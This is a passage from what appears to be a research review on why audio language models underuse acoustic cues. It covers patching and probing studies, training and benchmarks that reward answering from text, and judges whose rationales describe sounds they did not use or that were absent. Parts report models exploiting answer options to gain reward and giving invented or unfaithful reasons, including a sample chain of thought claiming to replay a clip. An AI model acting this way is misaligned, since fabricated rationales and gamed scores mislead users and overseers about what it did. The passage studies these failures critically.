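In the invented model, suppose input A has cheerful words in a cheerful voice and scores 4, while input B has the same words in a sad voice and scores 2. Several components of the network carry information about the voice, and overwriting one of them in B with its value from A raises B's score to 3.5. The patching effect is the increase of 1.5 divided by the original gap of 2, or 0.75, so this component carries three quarters of the voice's influence. But the model answers "happy" in all three runs, so a large patching effect can come from a cue that is too weak to change the answer.

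Patching needs a separate run for every component, and a model has many thousands. Attribution patching estimates the effects from the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as each activation changes:

$$\text{estimated change} = (a_A - a_B) \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial a}$$

If an activation is 0.8 higher in A and the score rises by 1.5 for each unit of activation near B, the estimate is 1.2. This differs from the full patch's result of 1.5 because the slope isn't constant between the two runs. *Who Wins the Conflict?* reduces this error by averaging the gradient over five points between the inputs. It then checks the estimates by keeping only the highest-ranked components, called a circuit, and replacing all other activations with those from the other run. The fraction of the original score difference that remains is called the circuit's faithfulness, which is unrelated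 to whether a model's rationales are faithful.

Back-patching is an attempt at a repair. It copies the vectors at the audio positions from a late layer into an early one, then lets the model continue from there:

$$h^{\text{early}}[\text{audio}] \leftarrow h^{\text{late}}[\text{audio}]$$

Researchers copy audio vectors from a model's late layers into earlier ones and measure the change in the share of answers that follow the audio. They reason that audio vectors come to resemble text vectors only in the late layers, perhaps too late to influence the answer as much as the text does. Copying them back makes the text-like audio vectors available to more of the model's layers.

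### When written words contradict spoken ones

*Who Wins the Conflict?* applies these tools to Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct and Ultravox v0.6. Its test items, adapted from Billa, pair synthetic speech with written text that contradicts it about an adjective (such as "open" or "closed"), a number, a duration or a negation. The researchers found one circuit for text and another for audio, each using 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox. At the positions where the evidence enters Qwen2-Audio, the two circuits hardly overlap (0.01 on a scale where 1 means identical). By the answer position, the overlap is between 0.66 and 0.89 across the two models.

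The researchers then disabled the text circuit by replacing its activations with their averages. When the audio and text conflicted over adjectives, the share of Qwen2-Audio's answers that followed the audio rose from 33% to 82%. When they conflicted over numbers, Ultravox's share rose from 18% to 95%. Disabling the audio circuit instead lowered these shares to 13% and 0%. The acoustic evidence was therefore available in the models, as the override explanation predicts.

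The experiment doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio. The models could only choose between the text's answer and the audio's answer, so weakening one was bound to favour the other. In a hypothetical model where the words count three times as much as the voice, deleting the words flips the answer even though nothing suppresses the voice. Evidence of suppression would have to show that the audio's own contribution shrinks when the text is present.

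Back-patching had smaller effects. Averaged over eight languages, it raised the share of answers that followed the audio from 0.30 to 0.46 in Qwen2-Audio and from 0.41 to 0.48 in Ultravox. In English, the gains were only 0.10 and 0.03. Patching from layer 15 to layer 4 worked best for English adjectives, from layer 31 to layer 6 for English negations, and from layer 31 to one of the first four layers for every kind of conflict in German and French. With natural voices, the average gains fell to 0.13 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.02 for Ultravox.

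These conflicts, like Billa's, are all about words. Text might override tone of voice in a different way or at a different stage.

### When no words compete with the tone

Peng and Nuchged used a logit lens to trace intonation and emotion through the language model. A logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate vector, showing which words would be most likely if the model stopped there. For intonation, they measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question gets a higher "question" score than a randomly chosen statement, where 0.5 is guessing. For emotion, they averaged a similar figure over the four labels. In eight of the 11 combinations of model and corpus, the highest AUC was between 0.81 and 1.00 and occurred in the late layers.

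They then compared the models' answers given the transcript, the recording, or the transcript with the cue written out. The measure is how much of the benefit of the written cue the model gets from the sound:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{recording} - \text{transcript}}{\text{transcript with cue} - \text{transcript}}$$

| Model | Question or statement (IViE) | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
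|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | excluded | 59% |

One combination of model and corpus was excluded because DeSTA2.5-Audio had trained on that corpus. Seven of the 11 combinations are classified as underuse, meaning that the model represents the cue correctly but doesn't fully express it in its answers. Phi-4's two emotion results count as loss, and Audio Flamingo 3 on CREMA-D has hardly any gap to explain. Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS has a weak internal signal, with an AUC of 0.63, so part of the problem may be that the model misreads the emotion.

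Most of these sentences have no emotional content for the model to follow instead of the acoustic evidence, so in those cases it underuses that evidence without the text overriding it. DeSTA2.5-Audio answered "statement" for every IViE clip unless the cue was written out, even though a probe could separate questions from statements perfectly. This could be a label prior, like the tendency to answer "neutral" in the emotion tests. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every question scored −1 and every statement −3, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but the model would still answer "statement" every time.

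One of Peng and Nuchged's interventions fits this reading. They took the difference between the average activations of two classes, scaled it, and added it to the vector at the answer position. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this raised the share of angry CREMA-D clips that the model labelled angry from 36.6% to 100%. But as they acknowledge, a large enough edit also makes the model mislabel some clips from the other class, so it shifts the model towards one answer without helping it tell the classes apart.

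They also patched in real activations. For each VESUS clip, they replaced the late-layer vector at the answer position with the vector from a matched clip in the opposite emotion. All 16 average shifts were in the predicted direction. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the log-odds of happy against sad moved by 0.9, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5. The shifts in Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio were between 3.3 and 5.2. The cue does affect the score, so "ignored" is too strong a word for these cases. It is still hard to say where the cue loses its influence, because by a late layer the model has nearly finished computing its answer, and replacing that vector is almost certain to affect the output.

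The evidence on intonation is weaker than it appears from the AUC. For three of the models, a simple classifier could extract between 0.23 and 0.41 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about whether an utterance was a question or a statement. The 95% interval for Audio Flamingo 3 included zero.

### When the prompt misdescribes the voice

In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a voice and a written claim about it. Their 3,594 items cover emotion, speaker identity and sarcasm. A typical prompt describes a happy voice as angry and warns that the description may not match the audio. Across six models, including Phi-4-multimodal and the 30-billion-parameter Audex, the text dominance ratio averaged 0.78. They analyzed the internals of only one model, Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct.

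A probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly from encoder layer 13 onwards and could still detect it after the projector. The researchers take this as evidence that paralinguistic information in general reaches the language model, but they probed only gender, which is an easy cue to detect. For emotion, the evidence comes from the model's answers. Without a written claim, the model named the right emotion for 54.1% of recordings, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

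The first interventions tried to strengthen the audio. On the emotion conflicts, the log-odds of the correct label against the claimed one started at about −7.4, or odds of roughly 1 to 1,600. The best back-patching setting raised the log-odds by 0.87, to odds of only about 1 to 700. Multiplying the audio vectors by 1.5, 2, 3 or 5 didn't restore answers based on the sound either, and multiplying by 5 cut the model's accuracy on a check of its basic ability from 100% to 10%.

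Back-patching's failure on tone is weak evidence that repairs for lexical conflicts don't work for tone, because in Banerjee and colleagues' tests it also failed on the English lexical conflicts for which it was developed. Over 300 items, the share of answers that followed the audio went from 0.207 to 0.213, with 14 items fixed and 12 broken. They had synthesised new speech with a different system and used the published layers without retuning them, so the procedure may just be very sensitive to its settings. They acknowledge that without a case where back-patching works in their setup, its failure on tone reveals little about the mechanism.

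They put more weight on the failure of amplification, which they think rules out a weak audio signal as the explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because language models of this kind usually rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer processes it, so tripling a vector's length may change its effect very little. There is also no case where amplification is known to work.

Weakening the text was more successful. In attention knockout, researchers block chosen positions in the model from attending to others. In multiple-choice questions, blocking the answer position from attending to the written claim changed almost nothing. When they blocked every position after the claim from attending to it, the share of answers that followed the sound rose from 0% to 53% for emotion and from 7% to 72% for gender. Apparently, information from the claim passes early on to the positions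 of the question and answer options, and from there to the answer position.

That block did a lot of damage, however. Accuracy on the basic check fell from 100% to 37% for the emotion items. A narrower block did better when the model described the speaker in its own words. Blocking the generated words from the claim in layers 10 to 21 reduced the share of descriptions with the false label from 100% to 38% for emotion and 43% for gender. About half the descriptions now named the right label, where none had before. Accuracy rose on items where the claim and the voice agreed, and the model could still use the claim when there was no recording, so the block hadn't simply deleted it. The samples are small, but this is the most direct evidence in the three studies that text can override tone or speaker identity. (Banerjee and colleagues say the repair doesn't work in multiple choice, which is hard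 to square with the gains from their broader block.)

### Cues that are missing or fade

The override explanation does not easily account for models that fail without misleading text. In *SonicBench*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 36 systems on 2,400 two-choice questions about physical properties of sound, such as pitch, loudness, tempo and distance, with no misleading text. The differences were well above the smallest that people can detect, and three listeners averaged 91% on a sample. The best system, Qwen3-Omni, scored 72%, and about half were close to the 50% expected from guessing. No system scored above 60% on direction, distance or velocity.

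Sun and colleagues locate most of this failure after the audio encoder. They trained small probes on the encoders of eight systems. Probe accuracy averaged at least 60% across the tasks for every encoder, while most of the full models scored near 50%. Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni were exceptions, and did about as well as their probes or better. But on questions about a single clip, probe accuracy for timbre, texture, counting, tempo and distance often fell below 60%.

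Those low scores are some of the best support for the idea that cues get lost, but each probe had only about 50 training and 50 test examples. On 50 two-choice questions, scores from guessing have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so 60% isn't far from chance. The texture result also shows that a failed probe doesn't prove a cue is absent. Five of the eight systems answered texture questions correctly 85% to 99% of the time, and the encoder's output was their only source for those answers. It is more plausible that distance cues were lost, because both the probes and the full models did badly on distance.

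A third possibility, between these two explanations, is that a cue reaches the language model and then fades. In *Beyond the Transcript*, a later study, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) probed Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Gemma-4 12B, which has no separate audio encoder. In Gemma, a probe at layer 4 could tell which of two speech segments had the higher pitch 97.9% of the time, but the model's own answers were right only 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Pitch, gender, accent, emotion, background scene and the stressed word all became harder to read between layers 10 and 25. In Qwen2.5-Omni, several cues faded between layers 2 and 11.

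Other cues are still present in the model's last layer, but the model makes little use of them. Peng and colleagues could use that layer to identify, with 96.2% accuracy, which word a speaker had prolonged. The model itself named the right word only 37.1% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

### Why a readable cue may not be usable

The gap between probes and answers exists partly because the probe has an easier task. For the pitch comparison, Peng and colleagues marked where each segment began and ended, averaged the activations within each, and trained the probe on the difference between the two averages. The model has to find the segments itself, keep track of both pitches, and connect the result to the word "higher" in the question. A probe is also trained on labelled examples of the exact task it is tested on, while the model has to rely on its general training.

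A probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the cue. In acted speech, angry voices tend to be loud, so a classifier could do well on anger by measuring loudness. When Peng and Nuchged broke the activations of Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 into simpler features, the ones that most affected the emotion answers on CREMA-D correlated with sound energy at 0.51 to 0.73. Sound energy may be a good cue to anger in acted clips, but it also rises when a speaker stands closer to the microphone.

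Later layers may also not use the part of the activation that the probe reads. If the invented model's equation were *s* = 3*w*, its activations could still contain *v*, and a probe could recover it perfectly, but overwriting *v* would never change the score. Training can change this, at least in Gemma and Qwen2.5-Omni. After Peng and colleagues trained small additions to the layers where cues faded, answers on the probed tasks improved by about 27 percentage points in each model. The accuracy of probes on the last layer rose by only 7 to 11 points, so the activations apparently already contained much of the information the models needed.

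These methods all need access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for Gemini or GPT-4o-Audio. Researchers have therefore traced only open models, mostly with 5 to 12 billion parameters. For the closed models that often serve as judges, the evidence comes from behaviour. Mangla, for example, found that the leading systems recognised many cues they didn't act on. This is consistent with overriding or underuse, but it can't show where in the model the cues lost their influence.

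## How training and benchmarks reward answering from text

Training is a plausible reason why some models barely use acoustic cues that probes can detect inside them. Developers usually start with an encoder trained on speech recognition, connect it to a language model using transcripts and captions, fine-tune the combined model on questions and answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning. Each stage adjusts the model to improve its output on the training examples. If the words alone are enough to produce the right output, training doesn't reward the model for also using the voice.

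### Learning from transcripts and captions

A speech recogniser learns by minimising

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(w_t \mid w_{<t}, x)$$

where *x* is the recording and *w* with index *t* is the *t*-th piece of the correct transcript. The transcript of "I'm fine" is the same whether the voice is steady or trembling, so an encoder that can't tell the two apart can do just as well as one that can.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transcription*, argue that this kind of training teaches models to suppress such cues as noise. The loss doesn't require that, because it neither rewards nor penalizes preserving the tremble. The probes showed that Whisper-style encoders do preserve such cues, but they could preserve more. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) presents a modified Whisper that makes slightly fewer transcription errors than the original and whose outputs contain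 more information about emotion, speaker, pitch and energy.

When developers connect the encoder to the language model, training on transcripts again doesn't directly reward learning who is speaking or in what mood. *Teaching LLMs to Hear Who Spoke What* (2026) makes this point in support of adding such labels. Captions are better in this respect, since a model can't write "a dog barks twice" from the words of a conversation. Some evidence also suggests that matching speech to text removes little information about the voice. In *Contrastive Learning for Task-Independent SpeechLLM-Pretraining* (2024), models that had gone through this stage could still be trained to classify voices about as well as a classifier working directly from the encoder. The information had survived, but the test doesn't show whether the models would have used it without that extra training.

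The best evidence that labels matter comes from a model that Zhang and colleagues trained on descriptions of the voice and background as well as transcripts, and on questions about those descriptions. On MMSU, a benchmark of questions about speech, it scored 55.7% on perception, compared with 44.8% for the best of three models of similar size. Without the new data, its perception score fell by 15 points and its reasoning score barely changed. Training on labels for the voice therefore improves answers about the voice, but this doesn't show that transcripts caused the original weakness, because practice on similar questions would help any model.

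Zhang and colleagues also point to a gap between reasoning and perception. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 77.6% on the reasoning questions in MMSU but only 42.7% on the perception questions. Some of this gap exists because the reasoning questions are easier to answer from text alone. When He, Du and colleagues (2025) replaced each recording with 30 seconds of silence in *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness*, the same model still answered 42.8% of the reasoning questions correctly, compared with 26.0% of the perception questions, where guessing gives 25%. About half of the 35-point gap therefore remained without the recordings.

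### Questions written without listening

Fine-tuning requires many questions about sound, and developers often have a text model write them from captions or labels. For a training set called AudioMCQ, He et al. had Qwen3-235B, which can't process audio, write 571,118 multiple-choice questions this way. They instructed it to write questions that no language model could solve without the audio, then had the same model check the questions for quality.

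He and colleagues tested these questions on three audio language models, again with silence. At least two of the three chose the right answer for 54.8% of the questions. If all three had guessed independently among four options, this would have happened only

$$3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 \times \tfrac{3}{4} + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 \approx 15.6\%$$

of the time. The instruction to make the audio necessary clearly wasn't enough.

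The share was 75.5% for questions derived from a dataset about reasoning over sounds, but 26.7% for questions about the timing of events. This makes sense, since you can rarely use general knowledge to work out whether a dog barked before a door slammed. General knowledge can help a lot with other questions, and Luo and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn useful knowledge about sound from text alone. The way the text model writes options may also make the right answer easier to guess. It takes that answer from a description of a real scene but has to invent the three wrong ones, so their details may fit together less well. He and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

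Captions can also be wrong. In *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write questions from Qwen2-Audio's captions and noticed that some captions mentioned music that wasn't in the recording. A model can't get the expected answer to a question about that music by listening. Even so, training on these questions produced a slightly higher score (69.9%) than training on human-written questions about the same recordings (68.6%). AudioMCQ also includes chains of thought that Qwen3 wrote from captions without the audio, so a model trained on them can learn to give reasons that weren't based on the sound.

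### Rewarding the right option

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The usual method for audio models is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In *Omni-R1*, the model answers each question four times, and an answer earns a reward *r* of 1 if it contains the correct option and 0 otherwise. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

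$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one of the model's four answers is right, its advantage is about 1.7, and the others each get about −0.6. These values are the same whether the model heard the sound or worked out the most likely option from the text. If all four answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Training therefore encourages guessing on questions that the model can answer from text only some of the time.

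Rouditchenko and colleagues tested whether a model needs audio to benefit from this training. They fine-tuned two models on AVQA, a set of human-written questions about recordings, with and without the recordings. They also fine-tuned the models on ARC-Easy, a set of written science questions unrelated to audio. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 1,000 questions from MMAU, a benchmark covering speech, music and other sounds.

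| Model | Fine-tuning | Tested with audio | Tested without audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | None | 52.7 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | AVQA with audio | 63.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | AVQA, text only | 58.8 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | ARC-Easy, text only | 60.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 65.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AVQA with audio | 68.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AVQA, text only | 65.6 | 49.2 |
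| Qwen2.5-Omni | ARC-Easy, text only | 68.2 | 51.7 |

Training on science questions raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score by 2.3 points, compared with 2.7 for training on AVQA with audio. For Qwen2-Audio, the gains were 7.5 and 10.5 points. Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the number of points that the recordings added to each model's score. After training with audio, this number rose from 16.6 to 16.9 for Qwen2.5-Omni and fell from 22.2 to 18.6 for Qwen2-Audio. Neither model learned to use the recordings much better, which supports the conclusion of Rouditchenko and colleagues that the training mainly improved reasoning from text.

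The result for Qwen2.5-Omni is uncertain, however. A score near 66% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so gains of 2 or 3 points could be partly noise, and AVQA without audio didn't help this model.

A follow-up from October 2026, *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* by Chen, Chen and colleagues, tested four training methods on two models and retested six published ones. GRPO raised Qwen2-Audio's MMAU score by 14.8 points with the real recordings and 11.2 points with silence. When every training recording was silent, the model still gained 7.6 points when tested with the real ones. When the researchers removed the answer options from the test, the gain from ordinary GRPO shrank to 2.3 points. They conclude that the models mostly learned to exploit the questions and options.

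Learning to answer in the expected form could account for a good part of the gain. After GRPO, the share of Qwen2-Audio's answers that weren't among the options fell from 17.2% to 7.6%, and its overall score rose from 45.2% to 60.0%. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.9% for Qwen2-Audio without this training, using a scorer that accepts correct answers in different words. The comparison is loose because the prompts may differ too.

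The averages also don't show which questions improved. Chen and colleagues followed 122 MMAU questions that Qwen2-Audio got wrong before GRPO and right afterwards. When silence replaced the recording, the trained model got 69 of them wrong again, so more than half of these corrections depended on the recording. The model still gained a lot with silence because much of that gain came on other questions. The AVQA model from *Omni-R1* is an exception to the general pattern. In the retest, it gained 4.2 points with audio and only 1.5 with silence.

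Training can also reward listening. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?*, Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026) trained Qwen3-Omni to ignore commands spoken by a distant bystander. They left the audio encoder unchanged, and the share of such commands the model ignored rose from zero to 91.3%.

### How much of a benchmark score needs the audio

If developers choose between models by their benchmark scores, a benchmark with questions that don't require listening has much the same effect as a weak reward. Foo and colleagues measured this for eight models on three benchmarks: MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro. Their first measure, text prior, is the extent to which a model can solve a benchmark from the written questions and general knowledge alone. They express it as a rate,

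$$R_{\text{TP}} = \frac{\text{accuracy without audio}}{\text{accuracy with audio}}$$

and remove the audio entirely, because silence can itself affect a model's answers. The average rate was 65.1% on MMAU, 60.5% on MMAR and 72.1% on MMAU-Pro. One MMAU question asks for the source of the "moo sound".

These rates sound worse than they are, because they give credit for lucky guesses. On MMAU, the models averaged 68.6% with audio and 44.6% without, and guessing gives 25%. A model that got nothing from the text would still have a rate of 25/68.6, or 36%. To correct for this, we can subtract 25 from both scores:

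$$\frac{44.6 - 25}{68.6 - 25} = \frac{19.6}{43.6} \approx 45\%$$

So the models kept a little under half of their above-chance score. The same correction gives 42% for MMAU-Pro and 29% for MMAR. The MMAR figure may still be too high, because He and colleagues put chance on that benchmark at 29.3% rather than 25%, which would lower the figure to 18%.

Foo and colleagues also tested the text-only language models underlying the audio models. These averaged 37.4% on MMAU, compared with 44.6% for the audio models when given no audio. Training on audio therefore seems to have made many models better at answering questions about sound without the recording. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9% without audio, up from 45.5% for its text-only predecessor, while DeSTA2.5-Audio stayed close to guessing (28.1%, compared with 28.4%).

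Foo and colleagues' second measure, audio reliance, is how much of the recording a model needs. They cut each clip into two to five equal segments and asked the question with each segment alone. On average, a model got 22% to 30% of each benchmark's questions right with the full clip and wrong without audio. The model failed on every segment for only 3.0% to 4.2% of those questions, or about 1% of all questions. They take these failures as a sign that the model needed information from more than one segment.

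The true share of questions that need more than a fragment is probably higher, because one right answer on any segment counts a question as solvable from a fragment. With five segments and four options, a model that guessed at random on each segment would have a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of being right at least once. The average scores are more informative. With half the clip, accuracy on the MMAU music questions fell only from 65.9% to 64.6%, but on speech it fell from 67.2% to 57.5%.

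Speech also showed the largest drops among the multiple-choice categories when the audio was missing. Removing a speech recording removes its words as well as the sound of the voice, so these drops don't show that models were using the voice. A system that transcribed every clip and ignored everything else would look highly dependent on audio in this test, even though it would have the text bias found in the conflict tests. A benchmark's text prior covers only what a model can get from the written question, so it understates how many questions a model can answer without acoustic evidence.

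### What a correct answer is worth as evidence

A model that can name a cow as the source of a "moo sound" without audio may still use the recording when it has one. Across the three benchmarks, models answered 26% to 40% of the questions correctly both with and without audio, but we can't tell from those answers whether the models used the text or the audio when they had both. He and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe such cases as models getting their answers solely from text. One could test which source a model uses by keeping the word "moo" in the question and playing a recording of a sheep.

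Text prior affects how strongly a correct answer suggests that the model used the audio. Suppose a model is equally likely to use the audio and score 68.6% on MMAU or to ignore it and score 44.6%. One correct answer moves the odds to 68.6/44.6, or about 1.5 to 1 in favour of listening. If the text were no help and a model that ignored the audio could only guess, the odds would be 2.7 to 1. A correct answer to the cow question would barely move the odds. Many answers together are stronger evidence, and the 24-point difference between the two averages shows that models make some use of the recordings.

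The same difference determines how much a training question can teach a model about listening:

$$\text{reward for listening} = P(\text{right} \mid \text{text and sound}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{text alone})$$

If a model answers the cow question correctly 98% of the time with the sound and 97% without it, listening adds 0.01 to the average reward. If it can tell a trembling voice from a steady one 90% of the time with the sound, but can only guess from the text and is right 50% of the time, listening adds 0.40.

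## How reasons come to describe sound that was not used or not there

A model that can answer "cow" without using the recording can also explain that answer without using it. If its training text included writing about cows, the model can describe a long, low call across an open field whether or not it used the sound.

### One token at a time

A model writes a rationale in the same way as any other text. It computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of the whole rationale is the product of these steps:

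$$P(r \mid x, q) = \prod_t P(r_t \mid r_{<t}, x, q)$$

Here *x* is the recording, *q* is the question with its instructions, and the middle term is everything the model has written so far. The recording is available at every step, but its influence can differ a lot from one word to the next. One way to express that influence is to compare a token's probability with and without the recording:

$$\frac{P(r_t \mid r_{<t}, x, q)}{P(r_t \mid r_{<t}, q)}$$

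A ratio of 1 means that the recording made no difference to that token.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge has written "The speaker sounds" and that the next word, "tired", has a probability of 0.30 with the recording and 0.10 without it. The ratio is 3, so the sound contributed to that word. The judge continues with "tired, with a", and now "slow" has a probability of 0.42 with the recording and 0.40 without it, a ratio of 1.05. Tired people usually speak slowly, so the judge can predict "slow" mostly from having written "tired". If this speaker is tired but talking fast, the judge has detected the tiredness and then described a pace that isn't in the recording.

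The judge could have written "I can't tell how fast she is speaking" only if its training had made such answers likely. Nothing in the procedure stops a model from describing a voice when the recording is silent.

The order of the verdict and the reasons affects which errors can occur. If a judge model rates a voice 2 out of 5 and then explains why, it generates the explanation from text that already includes the "2". If an engineer changed the "2" to a "4" before the model continued, the model would probably praise the same voice. Writing the reasons first removes that influence, but a false description can then affect the verdict.

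### Four ways a reason can go wrong

In a hypothetical recording, a woman says "I lost my job this morning" in a steady, fairly quick voice with a slight rasp. A judge rates her distress at 4 out of 5. Each of the following reasons for that rating would mislead a reader in a different way.

| Problem | What the judge writes | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cue | "She sobs before 'morning'" | Listen for the sob |
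| Cue inferred from the words | "Her voice is slow and heavy" | Keep the voice, change the words to "I found a job", and see whether the description changes |
| Real cue with no effect | "There is a rasp in her voice" | Remove the rasp and see whether the score changes |
| Stock vocabulary | "Her delivery is clear and expressive" | Try the sentence on other recordings |

The rasp is in the recording, so that reason is grounded, but it isn't faithful. An inferred cue can also happen to be true. If the woman had spoken slowly, "slow and heavy" would describe her correctly, and listening to the recording wouldn't reveal that the judge got it from the words. That makes inferred cues the hardest of the four to catch by reading rationales alone.

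Researchers have tested for invented cues since at least 2024. That year, in *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions*, Kuan, Huang and Lee asked models to caption recordings and to say whether a named sound was present. According to a 2025 survey, *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models*, the captions were accurate but the models struggled with the yes-or-no questions. Perhaps naming a sound in the question was enough to make it seem likely. The survey also describes the CMM benchmark, on which models tended to report sounds over-represented in their training data. Later work includes *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?* (2024), which tries stepwise reasoning about the audio as a remedy, and *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026).

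A yes-or-no test is easy to score because the tester chooses the missing sound, but a rationale can mention anything, so someone has to check each claim in it.

### Reasoning about a substitute for the sound

StepFun, a Chinese AI company, built a model to address the problem of inferred cues. In *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that language models usually do better on hard questions when they reason at length, but audio language models had often done worse. From case studies, they conclude that the models were reasoning about a transcript or caption instead of the sound, which they call textual surrogate reasoning. For example, a model asked why a song is melancholy would cite its sad lyrics rather than its minor key or falling melody. They attribute this to training, because developers usually teach audio models to reason using chains of thought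 from text models.

Their example is fairly benign, since readers can at least see where an answer came from when the model cites the lyrics. If the model bases its answer on the lyrics but gives a minor key as the reason, readers can't tell that it relied on the lyrics.

Step-Audio-R1 joins a frozen audio encoder to Qwen2.5 32B. StepFun first taught it to reason with text problems in mathematics, code and logic, and then repeated a cycle called modality-grounded reasoning distillation:

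1. The researchers select questions that depend on properties such as timbre, rhythm or pitch.
2. The current model writes several chains of thought for each question, under instructions to refer to acoustic features.
3. A filter keeps the chains that mention such features, reason coherently and, where the right answer is known, reach it.
4. The model trains on the chains that remain, together with text problems, and then goes through reinforcement learning.

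For questions about audio, the reward in the last step is

$$R = 0.8 \times [\text{answer correct}] + 0.2 \times [\text{reasoning present}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A right answer after an accurate description of the melody earns 1.0, and so does a right answer after an invented one. The filter doesn't separate them either, because "descending melodic contours" counts as an acoustic feature whether or not the melody descends. Requiring a correct answer helps somewhat, since false descriptions should lead to more mistakes, but only on questions that the model can't answer some other way.

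The filter could make the problem worse, because it removes the chains that openly cite the lyrics and keeps those in which the model has translated the lyrics into musical terms. Tian and colleagues don't report checking the surviving descriptions against the recordings, so it is hard to know how often the model did this.

Their main results compare the model with its predecessor, Step-Audio 2, on five benchmarks.

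| Benchmark | What it covers | Step-Audio 2 | Step-Audio-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | Spoken logic problems | 59.1 | 98.7 | +39.6 |
| Spoken MQA | Spoken mathematics problems | 88.8 | 95.2 | +6.4 |
| MMSU | Understanding and reasoning about speech | 64.3 | 75.9 | +11.6 |
| MMAU | Speech, music and other sounds | 78.0 | 77.7 | −0.3 |
| Wild Speech | Conversational speech | 51.1 | 70.6 | +19.5 |

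The average across the five benchmarks rose from 68.3% to 83.6%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro (81.5%) and just below the then-new Gemini 3 Pro (85.1%). But these gains are weak evidence for the diagnosis. The two benchmarks of spoken logic and mathematics account for 60% of the total gain, and a perfect transcript is enough to solve such problems. Training on written mathematics and logic would probably have raised those scores whatever the model wrote about sound. The score didn't improve on MMAU, the only benchmark of the five with music and environmental sounds. The gain on MMSU is more promising, but that benchmark mixes perception with reasoning, and Tian and colleagues report only the total score.

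Tian and colleagues also trained a version without the reward for writing reasoning. Its reasoning chains shrank from about 3,000 tokens to fewer than 1,500, while the full version's stayed between 2,300 and 2,800. The full version scored 77.7% on MMAU, and the version without the reward scored 76.5%. They take this as confirmation that the longer chains contain meaningful acoustic analysis, but a 1.2-point gap is weak evidence for that. If they used the 1,000-question version of MMAU, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and Step-Audio 2 had already scored 78.0%.

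A more direct experiment would repeat the whole cycle without the filter for acoustic vocabulary and see whether the gains disappear. The published ablations vary the reward and the choice of questions instead. (One of them does bear on invention. Training on questions that the model always got wrong, such as naming a car's brand from its engine noise, gave poor results, and adding unselected questions until there were 200,000 brought no improvement.)

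StepFun also trained its model to stop falsely claiming that it couldn't process sound. Originally, 6.76% of the model's answers to questions about audio made this claim. Filtering such answers out of the training data cut the rate to 2.63%, and training on 8,000 pairs of good and bad answers cut it to 0.02%. But this test counts only those denials, so a model can also do well on it by always answering as if it had heard the sound, even when it can't identify what the sound was.

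In one sample of this style, a user gives the model a 28-second clip of a song and asks for a maestro's appreciation. The model writes in its chain of thought that it is listening to the clip again and tapping its foot. The clip entered the sequence only once, as about 350 vectors. The model can draw on those vectors at every token, but it doesn't replay anything. It gives the key as C sharp minor and the tempo as about 72 beats per minute, which may well be right.

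Other details fail without any need to hear the song. The model spells a C sharp minor ninth chord with an A sharp, which that chord doesn't contain, and leaves out the D sharp that makes it a ninth. Its chain of thought praises the vocal harmonies in the chorus, but its final answer places the clip at the bridge, before the chorus arrives. Tian and colleagues present this sample as a demonstration of the model's ability to reason about sound. (A successor, described in *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), followed in April 2026.)

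### Who writes the reasons that judges learn from

Audio judges learn to write rationales by imitating examples. Those examples can come from very different sources, as they do for three judges built on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. SpeechJudge-GRM, from *SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compares the naturalness of two synthetic voices. SQ-LLM, from *SpeechLLM-as-Judges* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), describes and compares the quality of recordings. SageLM, from *SageLM* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compares voice assistants' spoken replies on their content and on whether the voice follows instructions.

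| Judge | Who wrote the training rationales | What the writer had | What training rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechJudge-GRM | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Both recordings and the text they were meant to read | Reproducing the rationales, then agreeing with human preferences |
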